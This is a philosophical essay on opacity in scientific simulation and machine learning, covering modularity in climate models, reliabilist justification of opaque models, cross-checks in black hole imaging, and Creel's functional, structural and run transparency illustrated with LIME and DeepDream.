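In 2014 the Red Bull Formula 1 team had an engine that performed badly after a software update. The team knew that the software was responsible but, according to Lenhard, could not trace the fault to any particular setting. He uses the story to introduce a wider claim, that modularity wears away in simulation modelling generally and not only in climate science. *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, published in 2018, is a little more cautious than the 2016 draft. Lenhard writes there that modularity "tends to degenerate", for reasons that belong to the method of simulation itself.

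The view he opposes goes back to a parable by Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence. Two equally skilled watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of a thousand parts. Tempus puts his together one part at a time. Hora makes units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and then joins ten of the larger units into a watch. Now and then the telephone rings, and whatever the watchmaker is holding falls apart.

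Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he gets through all thousand parts without a call, and the chance of that is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about once in 23,000 attempts. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but he finishes a unit with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and loses at most one unfinished unit when the telephone rings. He prospers and Tempus does not.

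Engineers draw a further lesson from Hora's method. If each unit has its own job, they can test, improve or replace it without taking the rest apart. Lenhard thinks it is seriously misleading to picture a simulation as an enormous watch of this kind, with the computer keeping track of more cogwheels than any watchmaker could. Unlike cogwheels, which have their shape before anybody puts them into the watch, the parts of a simulation get much of their shape while scientists are fitting them together.

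Tuning is Lenhard's main reason for thinking that the parts of a climate model cannot be judged separately. A cloud parameterization typically has more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most of them without a clear physical meaning. Modellers adjust one number while holding the others fixed and check the effect on the whole model, for instance on cloud cover over the tropics. The best value for each number therefore depends on all the others, including those in other parts of the model. Lenhard quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which wrote in 2007 that parameterizations "have to be understood in the context of their host models".

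He finds the same pattern in fields with much firmer theories. Chemical engineers use equations that relate the pressure and temperature of a substance, and they have to adjust many parameters before such an equation fits a particular substance well. Quantum chemists use density functional theory, which replaces the equations of quantum mechanics with something easier to compute. Versions with few parameters worked for simple crystals but were not accurate enough for chemistry. The method became useful to chemists around 1990, once they could include and adjust more parameters, but they now find it hard to say why the successful versions work. These adjustments make the parts of the models hard to judge, but without them the models would lose much of their accuracy.

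### Testing the whole model instead

Engineers have to verify that a program solves its equations correctly and validate it by showing that those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. The standard guides recommend doing both module by module, much as Hora built his watches, and then assembling the tested modules into a tested whole.

Lenhard argues that adjustable parameters do not fit into this framework. Until its parameters have values, a cloud scheme does not describe clouds definitely enough to be validated. Modellers choose those values to suit the rest of the model, so they can't first establish that the scheme is right in itself and only then test it against the world. Mostly they have to run the complete model and compare its behaviour with observations, and Lenhard thinks validation is restricted to such tests "at least to a certain extent". He allows that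 holism comes in degrees, so parts might still be tested separately where tuning has not tied them too closely together.

His conclusion is in tension with the example of C and D, because a model whose errors cancel can pass a test of its overall behaviour. Agreement with the observations used for tuning is especially weak evidence, since modellers adjusted the model until it agreed. Agreement with other observations, or with many different ones at once, is stronger evidence, but modellers still cannot tell from it which part of the model is responsible. Lenhard has since turned to a more pragmatic notion of understanding, which is less demanding than analytic understanding.

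### What the model comparisons could not explain

Lenhard and Winsberg also offered evidence from large projects in which research centres run their models under the same conditions and compare the results. One hope behind these projects was to find out which sub-models caused which errors.

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) began in 1989 with thirty-one groups, which included nearly everyone in the world who modelled the atmosphere. All of them used the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice, so differences between their results could not come from the ocean. Yet when the scientists reviewed the project in the late 1990s, they conceded that it had revealed errors they could not explain. Its successor, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), compared models that join an atmosphere to an ocean. According to Lenhard and Winsberg, tracing results to their causes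 was a central aim at first, but by the third phase the plans barely mentioned it. The Aqua-Planet Experiment made the task even simpler by replacing the Earth with a planet covered entirely by water, but its scientists also put off explaining the differences between models.

The aqua-planet case is the most telling of the three, because removing the continents should have made the sources of error easier to find. Even so, the cases only weakly support a claim of impossibility. O'Loughlin notes that these brief descriptions are almost all the evidence Lenhard and Winsberg give, and that they admit modellers tracked down some of the errors. He thinks the difficulty may lie in comparing so many different models at once rather than in how any one of them is built. A project can also drop an aim because it is slow and expensive to pursue, or because something else has become more urgent. The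 record up to 2010 fits the claim that tracing errors is "extremely difficult" quite well, but it cannot show that nobody will ever succeed.

### Why climate models may stay different

Lenhard and Winsberg take their holism to support convergence skepticism, the belief that climate science will keep many models with different forecasts. They seem to argue that if modellers could identify the best cloud scheme and the best ocean module, every centre could adopt them and the models would grow more alike. But a scheme that does well in one model may owe its success to the parts around it, so that success is not a reason for other centres to adopt it. Each centre therefore keeps improving the model it already has. Lenhard adds that centres regard the parts of their models that established theory does not settle as their own achievement, and try to keep them from one generation to the next. A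 new cloud scheme with a better theoretical basis takes years to develop and then has to compete with an old one that colleagues have tuned for a long time.

This conclusion can hold even if the claim of impossibility is too strong. Models will stay different as long as ranking their parts is so hard that few centres think it worthwhile to rebuild around another centre's parts. The limited later evidence fits this prediction. *Fixing high ECS models* (2022) reports that several models in the sixth phase of CMIP gave values for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, outside the range on which earlier models had agreed. But models can also drift apart for reasons unrelated to holism, such as new physics that only some of them include.

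Convergence skepticism does not cast doubt on whether the planet is warming, since different models can agree on the main result and differ on the amount or the region. A 1979 American scientific report compared two independently built global models and found their responses to carbon dioxide "basically consistent and mutually supporting". Jebeile and Crucifix write that scientists generally agree not to rely on a single model for projections, and so use groups of them. If Lenhard and Winsberg are right, this practice is not a temporary measure until someone builds the best model.

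### Creel on locating a success without explaining it

Creel asks instead how much modellers would gain from analytic understanding if they had it. Her example is a model of elections that the economist Ray Fair published in 1978, in which a strong economy outweighs the other causes and the party in power wins again. Later researchers found the correlation fairly robust. The model's successes are easy to trace to its economic component. But the correlation doesn't explain how a strong economy leads people to vote for the government, and political scientists were not satisfied until somebody could explain this. Creel concludes that someone can locate the source of a success or failure and still find the model opaque.

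Her example is much simpler than a climate model, but her point applies to climate models too. Suppose modellers learned that the cloud scheme caused most of the excess warmth in the Arctic. They would know where to look, but not whether the scheme made too many clouds, made them at the wrong height or let them trap too much heat. Each of these faults would need a different repair. Lenhard and Winsberg could accept this and might add that locating a fault is only the beginning of understanding it, and that climate modellers often cannot even locate it.

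However, modellers can sometimes explain an error without being able to locate it in particular parts of the model. In the example with A and B, they might discover that A makes the air too moist and that B turns moist air into too much cloud. They would then understand why the error jumps to 5 °C when both are present, and could predict what a drier version of A would do, but they still could not say how much of the 5 °C error was due to A.

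## Trusting an opaque model because it is reliable

Many biologists trust what they see through a microscope, though they could not explain how its lenses bend light. Durán and Formanek, who call their view computational reliabilism, hold that scientists can trust computer simulations for similar reasons, even if nobody will ever examine all the steps of the computation.

Humphreys himself compared computers with instruments, but he thought the likeness had limits. Ratti (2026) explains in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys held that instruments took over some of the work of perceiving, while computing pushes people out of the centre of science altogether. A neural network builds its own internal representations, which scientists may be unable to translate into terms they use.

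Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, mentions three reasons people trust a microscope: the laws of optics guide its construction and calibration, the user has prior knowledge of what she is looking at, and a trained community can reject a bad observation. The user need not know any optics, but other people do. Nobody has a comparable theory of the function that a large neural network has learned, so trust in a network has to rest more heavily on the other reasons.

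### The reliabilist principle

Durán and Formanek adapt their principle from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a bad machine is luck, but if a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, and the drinker can expect this without knowing how the machine works.

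In the version for simulations, the principle runs:

If S's belief in p at time t results from m, then S's belief in p at t is justified.

Here S is a person, m is a reliable computer simulation, and p is a claim about its results. The claim can be specific (the results show warming in the Arctic) or general (the results are accurate enough for their intended use). The principle does not require S to have checked the calculation.

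Goldman's kind of reliabilist requires a process to be reliable but does not require anyone to show that it is. Scientists spend a great deal of time testing their simulations and arguing about the tests, and Durán and Formanek think Goldman's view leaves out this work. They therefore also require a researcher who relies on a test of a simulation to be able to give reasons for thinking that the test is reliable. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, starts from a random distribution of households. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the simulation's results, however good the rest of the code is.

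They call this a "retrospective reliability chain" and admit they cannot say where it ends. I doubt this counts much against them, because the same is true of instruments, which people calibrate with other instruments.

### Four sources of reliability in an epidemic simulation

Durán and Formanek name four possible sources of a simulation's reliability. One of their examples, Marco Ajelli and colleagues' simulation of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, can show how each would apply. Every agent in it stands for a person, and the researchers used detailed population data to decide who meets whom. They borrowed a model from transport research for commuting between towns.

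**Verification and validation.** To verify a program, modellers test the algorithms and the software on the machine that will run it, and look for human mistakes in the inputs and for errors that come from calculating in steps. One test that would suit the Italian model is to remove the households and the commuting, so that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If nobody is immune at the start, the fraction z of a large population that eventually catches the disease in a major outbreak is then roughly the solution of

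z = 1 − e^(−R₀z),

where R₀ is the average number of people infected by one early case. For R₀ = 1.5 this gives z ≈ 0.58. If the simplified program infects 40 percent of the population instead, it contains a mistake.

To validate the model, researchers would compare its results with measurements, perhaps the weekly case counts of a past Italian epidemic. They would then have to judge whether the model would be similarly accurate under the conditions they want to study, and whether that accuracy is enough for their purpose.

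In **robustness analysis**, researchers ask whether quite different models give the same result and, if so, which shared structure produces it. Ajelli and colleagues compared their simulation with GLEaM, which divides the world into regions around airports and leaves out most of the detail about who meets whom. The epidemic peaked at almost the same time in both models, but it infected 5 to 10 percent more of the population in GLEaM. The researchers attributed this difference to GLEaM's simpler picture of contacts.

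The two models agreed with each other, but they shared exactly the same initial and boundary conditions, so a mistake in those could have moved both peaks together. Their agreement is therefore not enough to support Durán and Formanek's conclusion that both models correspond well to the actual timing of an epidemic.

**A history of successes and failures.** A new simulation gains some credibility if its techniques have worked before. Transport researchers, for instance, had already used the commuting model. Failures are informative too. Durán mentions Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses of radiation, and says such cases changed how people write software. But a technique that has worked well in one field may do badly in another.

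Experts choose a model's assumptions and decide which results are plausible. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, expected a gap of 5 to 10 percent between the two models because GLEaM represents contacts more simply. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source of reliability because it can be idiosyncratic, and they consider verification and validation stronger. They do not try to measure how much each source contributes.

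### Extending the view to machine learning

Machine learning poses a harder problem for this view, because a network can have an impressive record and still be worthless. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Given one random photograph from each group, it would rate the criminal's as the more criminal 95.4 percent of the time. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it did not seem to be just memorizing the pictures.

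Durán argues that they were still not justified in calling anyone a criminal on this basis. Their network had no connection with what people know about crime, such as the fact that laws decide who counts as a criminal. He therefore extends computational reliabilism with three types of "reliability indicator": technical performance, the use of accepted scientific knowledge, and whether the relevant community has debated and tested the system's results.

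Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches a large body of biomedical knowledge. Researchers used it to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the original team largely accepted this. Durán counts the debate towards the algorithm's reliability. It seems more natural to say that it made the scientists' conclusion more reliable, since they now knew which patients to exclude.

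A defender of transparency could also use the case of the faces as support. Durán concedes in a footnote that someone who found out which features the network used might have seen that they were scientifically irrelevant. Ratti describes the general problem, which researchers call a shortcut. A network may sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by some non-medical mark in the image. It will do very well in tests until the images lack the mark.

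Sympathetic critics have found other gaps. Durán says that he will not discuss what enables an indicator to confer reliability, and he leaves open how to weigh conflicting indicators. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) agrees with him that transparency is the wrong standard, but presents the first omission as one of its main differences with him. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds a new indicator, complementarity, which a person and a system have when they do better together than either does alone.

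*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a more practical difficulty. When a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree about a patient, computational reliabilism seems to recommend following whichever is more reliable. But the system might be right in 92 percent of all cases and the doctor in 88 percent, while the doctor does better than the system with patients over eighty. If this patient is eighty-five, the recommendation depends on whether one compares them on all patients or only on those over eighty, and the theory does not yet specify which comparison to use.

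Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that nobody can assess reliability without considering the people who use the system and the ethical stakes. They add that a person who relies on its results to guide action needs a justification that is available to her, and will usually need institutions that divide up the work of providing it. This view is stricter than the simple principle, on which S could be justified without having any reasons. But S still need not understand the algorithm, since her reasons could be about its tests.

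### Lenhard on getting to know a model's behaviour

A person can be justified in believing a result without understanding it. Lenhard thinks that opaque simulations can provide a kind of understanding as well as justification. His 2006 paper, *Surprised by a Nanowire*, discusses a simulation that Uzi Landman and colleagues published in 1990. They calculated how atoms move when a nickel tip approaches a gold surface and then withdraws. In the simulation, gold atoms jumped to the tip before it touched the surface, and the tip pulled out a thin gold wire as it withdrew, which the researchers had not expected.

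The researchers had put the forces between the atoms into the program, but they could not have derived the wire from those forces without running it. They could, however, learn when a wire would form by varying the conditions and watching the pictures. Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding, which scientists have when they can predict and control how a model behaves, even if the calculation that produces the behaviour remains opaque to them.

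Lenhard applies the idea to climate models in his part of a joint article, Gramelsberger, Lenhard and Parker (2020), *Philosophical Perspectives on Earth System Modeling*. Modellers who have adjusted a model many times acquire "a feel" for which changes will produce which behaviour, much as technicians do with a machine. He also compares them to a chess player who understands her opponent in that she knows what move to expect. He considers this a weaker kind of understanding than deriving the behaviour from known laws, and he doesn't say that climate scientists should settle for it.

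A feel for how a model behaves would still be useful. A modeller might know that raising a certain cloud parameter cools the tropics, and use this to correct the model, without knowing why it happens. But she learned this from past runs, so her feel for the model may mislead her if she changes it a great deal or applies it to a very different climate.

### Whether a good record covers new conditions

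A program's record has the same limit. Suppose a program has passed 300 independent tests without a failure. If it failed 1 percent of the time, the chance of such a record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so the testers have fairly good evidence that it fails less often than that. But the evidence only concerns cases like the ones they tested. Durán prefers to think of reliability as a propensity, meaning that a reliable algorithm would usually be right over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. On this definition a model can be reliable about a future climate. The definition does not help anyone find out whether it is.

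Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments in the United States. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best. Perhaps the doctors were sometimes wrong, but the system's American record clearly did not give a Korean hospital enough reason to trust it.

He also describes a system that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction fitted the data because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care. If a hospital had relied on the score to send them home, it would have taken away the care that made the prediction true, creating new conditions in which the model fails.

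Climate projections are the hardest case, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then, and there are no earlier centuries of rapid industrial warming to test the models on. Durán and Formanek admit that data in climate science are too scarce for validation to provide much of the justification, and say that it comes "by and large" from expert knowledge, which is a weak source by their own ranking. Agreement between models helps less if the models share assumptions. As with sub-models C and D earlier, errors that cancel in today's climate may not cancel in a warmer one.

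In her part of the joint article, Gramelsberger draws on the climate scientist Corinne Le Quéré to describe how modellers have coped with missing observations. When researchers began to model carbon in the oceans, they lacked key data, and so the first published results "initially take the place of the truth". Later observations often contradict the models and lead modellers to try new ideas. Global climate models are at a more mature stage, where observations are good enough to rule out the worst results. This is a good reason to trust what they show about the climate of recent decades. Whether it is also a good reason to trust a projection depends on how similar the processes in the recent and projected climates are, which scientists have to judge partly from physics rather than from the models' record.

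### Matching the world and calculating correctly

Apart from the problem of new conditions, Beisbart finds another gap in Durán and Formanek's argument. If a computation is correct, its result follows from the model and the starting conditions, but that result may still not fit the world. Modellers validate a simulation to find out whether it does.

A simulation's output can match the world even when the program solves the model's equations incorrectly. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and the exact solution of the model's equations is 12. If a programming mistake takes off 2, the output is 10, and the simulation passes its comparison with the world although both the model and the calculation are wrong. Some simulations cannot be validated at all because they have no counterpart in the world. Beisbart's example is a simulated world of particles that attract each other by an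 altered law of gravity, where the programmer can still calculate correctly or incorrectly.

Durán and Formanek could answer that a forecaster needs only the 10. That seems right as long as she stays within conditions where the forecasts have been good. But a scientist who wants to know what her equations imply would learn something false from this program, so she needs verification and cannot substitute validation for it.

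### Cross-checks in black hole imaging

Astronomers who image black holes have learned in practice how to trust methods that might mislead them. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world into one with the resolution of a dish as wide as the Earth. It takes so few samples that many different images fit the same data, and an imaging algorithm has to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is smooth. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) ask whether astronomers could use opaque algorithms to make these images.

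So far the collaboration has relied on conventional algorithms, and it uses several to guard against errors from their assumptions. For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the team produced many images with different algorithms and settings. They accepted the ring because it appeared in most of the images, but treated the bright spots on it as artifacts because their positions changed with the method.

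Doboszewski and Elder found the worst opacity in the simulations that astronomers use to interpret the images. These calculate how hot, magnetized gas flows around a black hole. The collaboration compared them with eleven observational constraints on Sagittarius A*, and no model satisfied all eleven. Two of the standard models met nine, missing only constraints on how the source varies over time. Six less standard models seemed to satisfy every constraint, but each failed at least one when the team analysed longer runs. The team could not tell whether the models lacked some physics, a measurement was wrong or the numerical methods were at fault. This is very close to the problem that Lenhard and Winsberg described in climate models, and Doboszewski and Elder think that here scientists do need to understand how the models work internally.

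They are more relaxed about machine learning, which the collaboration had not yet used in its official imaging papers. The attraction is speed, since it published its image from the 2018 observations only in 2024. Doboszewski and Elder look at three methods:

- R2D2, developed for another radio telescope, improves an image in stages, with a different deep neural network at each stage.
- α-DPI uses a deep network to estimate features such as the diameter of the bright ring, and how uncertain the estimates are.
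- PRIMO uses no deep network and is easier to follow, but it learned what black holes look like from 30,720 snapshots of gas simulations.

R2D2 and α-DPI are opaque, but they do jobs that conventional methods already do, so astronomers can compare the results. PRIMO is the most transparent of the three methods, but astronomers trust it least because it is harder to check. Its image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 is about twice as sharp as the original, and nothing else can confirm the extra detail. PRIMO also relies on an assumed mass for the black hole that came partly from the earlier analysis of the same data, so its agreement with that analysis is not fully independent.

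Doboszewski and Elder want any such algorithm to be trained on data that cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and they want researchers to keep track of the biases their choices introduce. In cosmology, for example, a network trained on only one family of simulated universes learned to estimate the density of matter from a single galaxy to within about 10 percent, but it failed on galaxies from another family. Doboszewski and Elder also want astronomers to test an algorithm first on cases where other methods have already given answers. Beyond those cases, they think astronomers should accept its results only where independent methods agree.

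If these conditions hold, they see "little reason" to insist on interpretable models, whose workings people can read from the start, or on explanations added afterwards. They add that if reliability can be established for something as remote as a black hole, it can probably be established in many easier cases. They do not extend this argument to courts, where a defendant may have a right to know the reasons for a decision.

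Their example of harmless opacity, a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope, shows how much human checking this takes. Volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used these to train a classifier, which then picked out 2,487 more possible trails. Astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701, or 68 percent. They didn't need to know how the classifier worked, because they could look at each picture themselves. Climate scientists can't yet check projections for 2100 against observations, and since their models share many assumptions, they would also find it hard to show that the models agree independently.

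## Creel on three kinds of transparency

Creel divides transparency into three kinds because someone who suspects that a climate model produces too many clouds needs different information from someone who suspects a faulty memory chip. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, with its actual hardware and data. She argues that researchers can often improve the kind they need without having the other two.

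### Functional transparency and kludged climate code

An algorithm is an abstract procedure. Long division is the same algorithm whether it is done on paper or by a computer program, and programmers can write it in many languages and arrange the code in many ways. A system is functionally transparent to someone who knows the general rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. She can say roughly what it will do with a new input and judge whether the rules make sense, even if she has never seen the code.

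Sometimes nobody has this knowledge because nobody wrote the algorithm. In genetic programming, a computer assembles programs from a large pool of fragments and tests them on a task. It then swaps pieces between the most successful programs, changes some pieces at random and repeats the process. The winning program may be long and strange. Its makers know how they produced it and what general type of program it is, but they may not know what rules it follows.

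Programs that people write by hand can also lose functional transparency, and Creel's example is a climate model full of kludges. Suppose a model's documentation gives a simple rule linking cloud cover to humidity. Years ago the model kept crashing over warm oceans, so a programmer added a line that limits cloud cover there to 90 percent. The line is easy to read, but the program now carries out a different algorithm from the documented one. After a few hundred such fixes, nobody can say which algorithm the program carries out.

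### Structural transparency and two cosmology programs

Structural transparency requires a programmer to understand how the parts of the code work together to produce the result, as well as being able to read it. Software designers try to show this structure in a diagram of modules and their connections. A programmer who understands it can look for the source of unexpected behaviour, and change one part with some idea of what will happen to the rest.

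Creel mentions the ready-made integration functions that Python programmers use. Such a function may accept data of an unusual type and return a number without warning, even though it has not done the calculation the programmer expected. The programmer can't easily find this mistake by tracing her own code, because it comes from her assumption about code that other people wrote.

Her main case comes from the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies to learn about the matter and dark energy in the universe. Creel says that the survey's scientists implemented the same model with two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, and that comparing them exposed errors that cosmologists had not known about. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (2017) gives a slightly different account. The scientists compared two larger programs, built on frameworks called CosmoSIS and CosmoLike. The first program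 calls CAMB for part of the calculation, and the second calls CLASS. This comparison exposed the coding errors that the scientists report, which they do not attribute to CLASS or CAMB.

Still, the way the scientists searched for the errors supports Creel's point. They compared intermediate quantities, such as distances, as well as the final predictions, and they varied 27 parameters one at a time. If two programs agree on the distances but disagree on a quantity calculated from them, the error is probably in that calculation. After correcting the coding errors, the scientists worked on numerical details such as the accuracy of the integrals. The remaining disagreement was tiny compared with the survey's measurement uncertainty (Δχ² = 0.045, where a gap of one standard error in a single independent measurement would be 1).

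This comparison would not have revealed a mistake in anything the two programs shared. For instance, CLASS and CAMB used the same fitted formula for how matter clusters on small scales.

### Run transparency, cosmic rays and arrest records

Some faults arise while a program is running, rather than from its algorithm or code. Balloons carry telescopes high into the atmosphere to measure radiation left over from the early universe, and cosmic rays there can flip bits in the telescopes' electronics. If a computer stores the number 5 as 00000101 and a cosmic ray flips the first digit, the number becomes 133. To find such an error, engineers need to know the state of the hardware and the stored data during that run. According to Creel, balloon experiments use circuits that are less sensitive to cosmic rays and can detect and repair the flips that still happen.

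Her other case is the risk scores that some American courts use when setting bail or sentencing. These scores often depend on how many times the police have arrested the defendant before. If two people have each committed ten offences, in neighbourhoods where the police make an arrest for 40 percent and 20 percent of offences respectively, the first has four arrests and the second has two, so the first gets a higher score for the same conduct. A defendant could read the formula and the code without finding anything wrong, because he would need to know how the police came to make the arrests.

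This case stretches the definition of run transparency. The skewed arrest records affect every run that uses them, whereas a cosmic ray affects only one. Someone could have a perfect record of a run, including all its inputs, and still not know that the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily. Creel counts knowledge of how people collected the data as part of run transparency, and a court should certainly have that knowledge. But it comes from studying the police and can't be obtained by examining the computer.

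### Having one kind without another

Creel claims that each kind of transparency can occur without either of the others. It's worth checking this pair by pair.

An accountant may know that her software calculates depreciation by dividing an asset's cost equally over ten years, but never have seen the code. She has functional transparency without structural transparency. Creel's example of the reverse is a small neural network. Someone who has all its weights can trace every unit's response to a photograph and still not know what rule the network uses to tell dogs from cats.

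The reverse case is less clear than Creel suggests. If structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out an algorithm, it seems to require knowing which algorithm that is. She also says that an observer of the network would not know how much each unit contributed to the result, which sounds like a lack of structural transparency too. Her claim works better if structural transparency means knowing the parts and how they are connected, which is how she often uses the term.

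Functional and run transparency are easier to separate. If a court publishes the formula for its risk score, a defendant can know the algorithm without knowing where the arrest figures came from. Conversely, for one run of a neural network, an engineer may have the input photograph, a complete log and a hardware test that found no faults, but not know what general rule the network follows.

Researchers can have structural transparency without run transparency, or the reverse. The programmers of a balloon telescope may understand their code perfectly and still miss a flipped bit. The chemical engineers whom Lenhard visited could record the data they gave their commercial package and test the machine it ran on, but they could not see its code.

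If Creel is right about this independence, Humphreys expected too much from breaking a model into steps. On her reading, he thought that someone who could do this and justify each step would also come to understand the algorithm.

### LIME and the explanation of one decision

Creel then applies her scheme to two tools for explaining neural networks, both about ten years old. The first is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* A user can apply it to any classifier without looking inside. For a classifier that sorts texts by topic, it works like this:

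1. The program represents the text as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing words at random, and runs the classifier on each copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight π, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original text.
4. It fits a linear model g, which simply adds up a number for each word present, to the classifier's outputs f. It tries to make the sum of π · (f − g)² over all the copies as small as possible while using only a few words, perhaps ten.
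5. It shows the user those words and their numbers.

For pictures, the program greys out patches of the image where it would have removed words.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the result with a patient whom a classifier diagnoses with flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. Creel shortens this to "sneeze, headache, no fatigue => flu", as if all three supported the diagnosis. The original is more useful to a doctor because it also shows what counted against flu.

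A multiplication shows what "local" means here. Take a system that computes

f = x₁ · x₂.

The best linear approximation is x₁ + x₂ − 1 near the point (1, 1) and −x₁ + x₂ + 1 near (1, −1). At (1.1, 0.9), for example, the first formula gives 1.0, and the true value is 0.99. A user would correctly conclude that increasing x₁ raises the output near the first point and lowers it near the second, but would go wrong by applying either formula elsewhere. At (2, −1), the first formula gives 0, but the true value is −2.

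Neither formula shows that the system multiplies. Somebody who collected many such formulas might notice that the number in front of x₁ always equals the value of x₂, and could then work out the rule. Ribeiro and colleagues had something similar in mind when they added a procedure that picks a small, varied set of explanations to show the user. Such a pattern is much harder to spot in a network with thousands of inputs.

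The published form of LIME removes features, whereas this example makes small changes to numbers, and removal adds a difficulty. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and that removing a feature sets it to 0. The output is 1 with both present and 0 in the other three cases. If all four cases count equally, the best linear fit gives each feature a weight of ½. If the case with both features removed counts for almost nothing, each gets a weight of nearly 1. The explanation therefore depends on how fast the user makes π fall with distance, even though the system is unchanged. The same problem arose in dividing the 5 °C error between sub-models A and B, which produced the effect together.

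### The dumbbell with an arm

Creel's second example comes from Google. In a 2015 blog post, *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described how they made pictures of what a trained image classifier responds to. They started with an image of random noise and gradually changed it to make the classifier respond more strongly to it as, say, a banana. The usual way to do this reverses the training procedure. The weights stay the same, and the computer adjusts each pixel x in the direction that raises the score s for "banana":

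x ← x + η · ∂s/∂x.

This did not work well until the researchers also required the image to resemble natural photographs in some respects, for instance by having correlated neighbouring pixels. The pictures therefore reflect this requirement as well as the network.

When they did this for "dumbbell", the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that "maybe" the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They soon released their code under the name DeepDream. As Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) recount in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google researchers later used the same techniques to show what individual neurons do, which led towards attempts to work out a network's internal mechanism.

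Creel counts the dumbbell pictures as a gain in run transparency because the researchers learned something from them about the training photographs. This makes sense if the training was a run and the photographs were its input. But the researchers had only a guess about the photographs, and they would have had to look through them to check it. The pictures show more directly that adding an arm raises the score for "dumbbell", which is a fact about the rule the network has learned. The example therefore seems to fit functional transparency at least as well.

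She makes a better point about why the researchers considered the arm a mistake. Whether it is an artifact depends on what people want the network to do, so no one can tell from the pictures alone. People lift dumbbells, so an arm is good evidence that the object in a photograph is a dumbbell. The network would do well with photographs from a gym but might do badly with a shop's catalogue. Even when researchers do want to remove the arm, they can't easily tell which neurons to change, so they usually retrain the network with more suitable photographs.

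Neither LIME nor these pictures explain how training led to one set of weights rather than another. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) lists Creel among those who have analysed the opacity of predictions, and argues that no one has yet thoroughly analysed why the learning is opaque. Creel allows functional transparency to apply to either of the two algorithms in a machine-learning system, and invites others to subdivide her categories. But an engineer can know the learning algorithm completely and still not know why it produced this network from these photographs.

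### Whether a substitute makes the original transparent

Creel calls LIME's list of symptoms a type of functional transparency, but concedes that it "is not the way that the original system decides", because the original system never builds a linear model of a few symptoms. These views are hard to reconcile if functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Someone who knows that f is close to x₁ + x₂ − 1 near one point knows a different algorithm that gives similar answers there.

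Creel could defend LIME by claiming less for it. When the linear model fits well, the user learns how the original system's output would change if certain words were missing. This is partial knowledge of the system's behaviour, and a doctor may need nothing more. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* reads Creel roughly this way, as holding that explanation methods can make models transparent enough for the purposes researchers often have. But the user learns only which outputs go with which inputs, and many different algorithms could produce the same outputs from those inputs.

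The explanation then has to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the original system responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers that used at most ten words for any text, so they could know which words those were. LIME found more than 90 percent of them. This is good evidence that the method works for simple classifiers, but people need explanations mainly for complicated ones, where nobody has a list of the right words to check against.

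"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges two limits of LIME. If a classifier labels every brownish photograph as "retro", no patch of the image explains the label, because the colour is everywhere. And if the classifier's output is highly non-linear even close to the case in question, no linear model will fit. The user can measure how well the linear model matches the network's responses to the altered copies. But a photograph with half its patches greyed out looks unlike anything in most training sets, so those responses may be a poor guide to how the network treats ordinary photographs. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), also warns that LIME's linear approximation "can be very different" from the network.

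An unfaithful explanation can look reasonable. In the simulated collisions that Genovese and colleagues studied in 2026, a physicist who knew only which variable best distinguished the flagged events would have had a sensible but unfaithful explanation of why they were flagged. To detect this, researchers have to change the variable the explanation names and see whether the model's score changes as expected.

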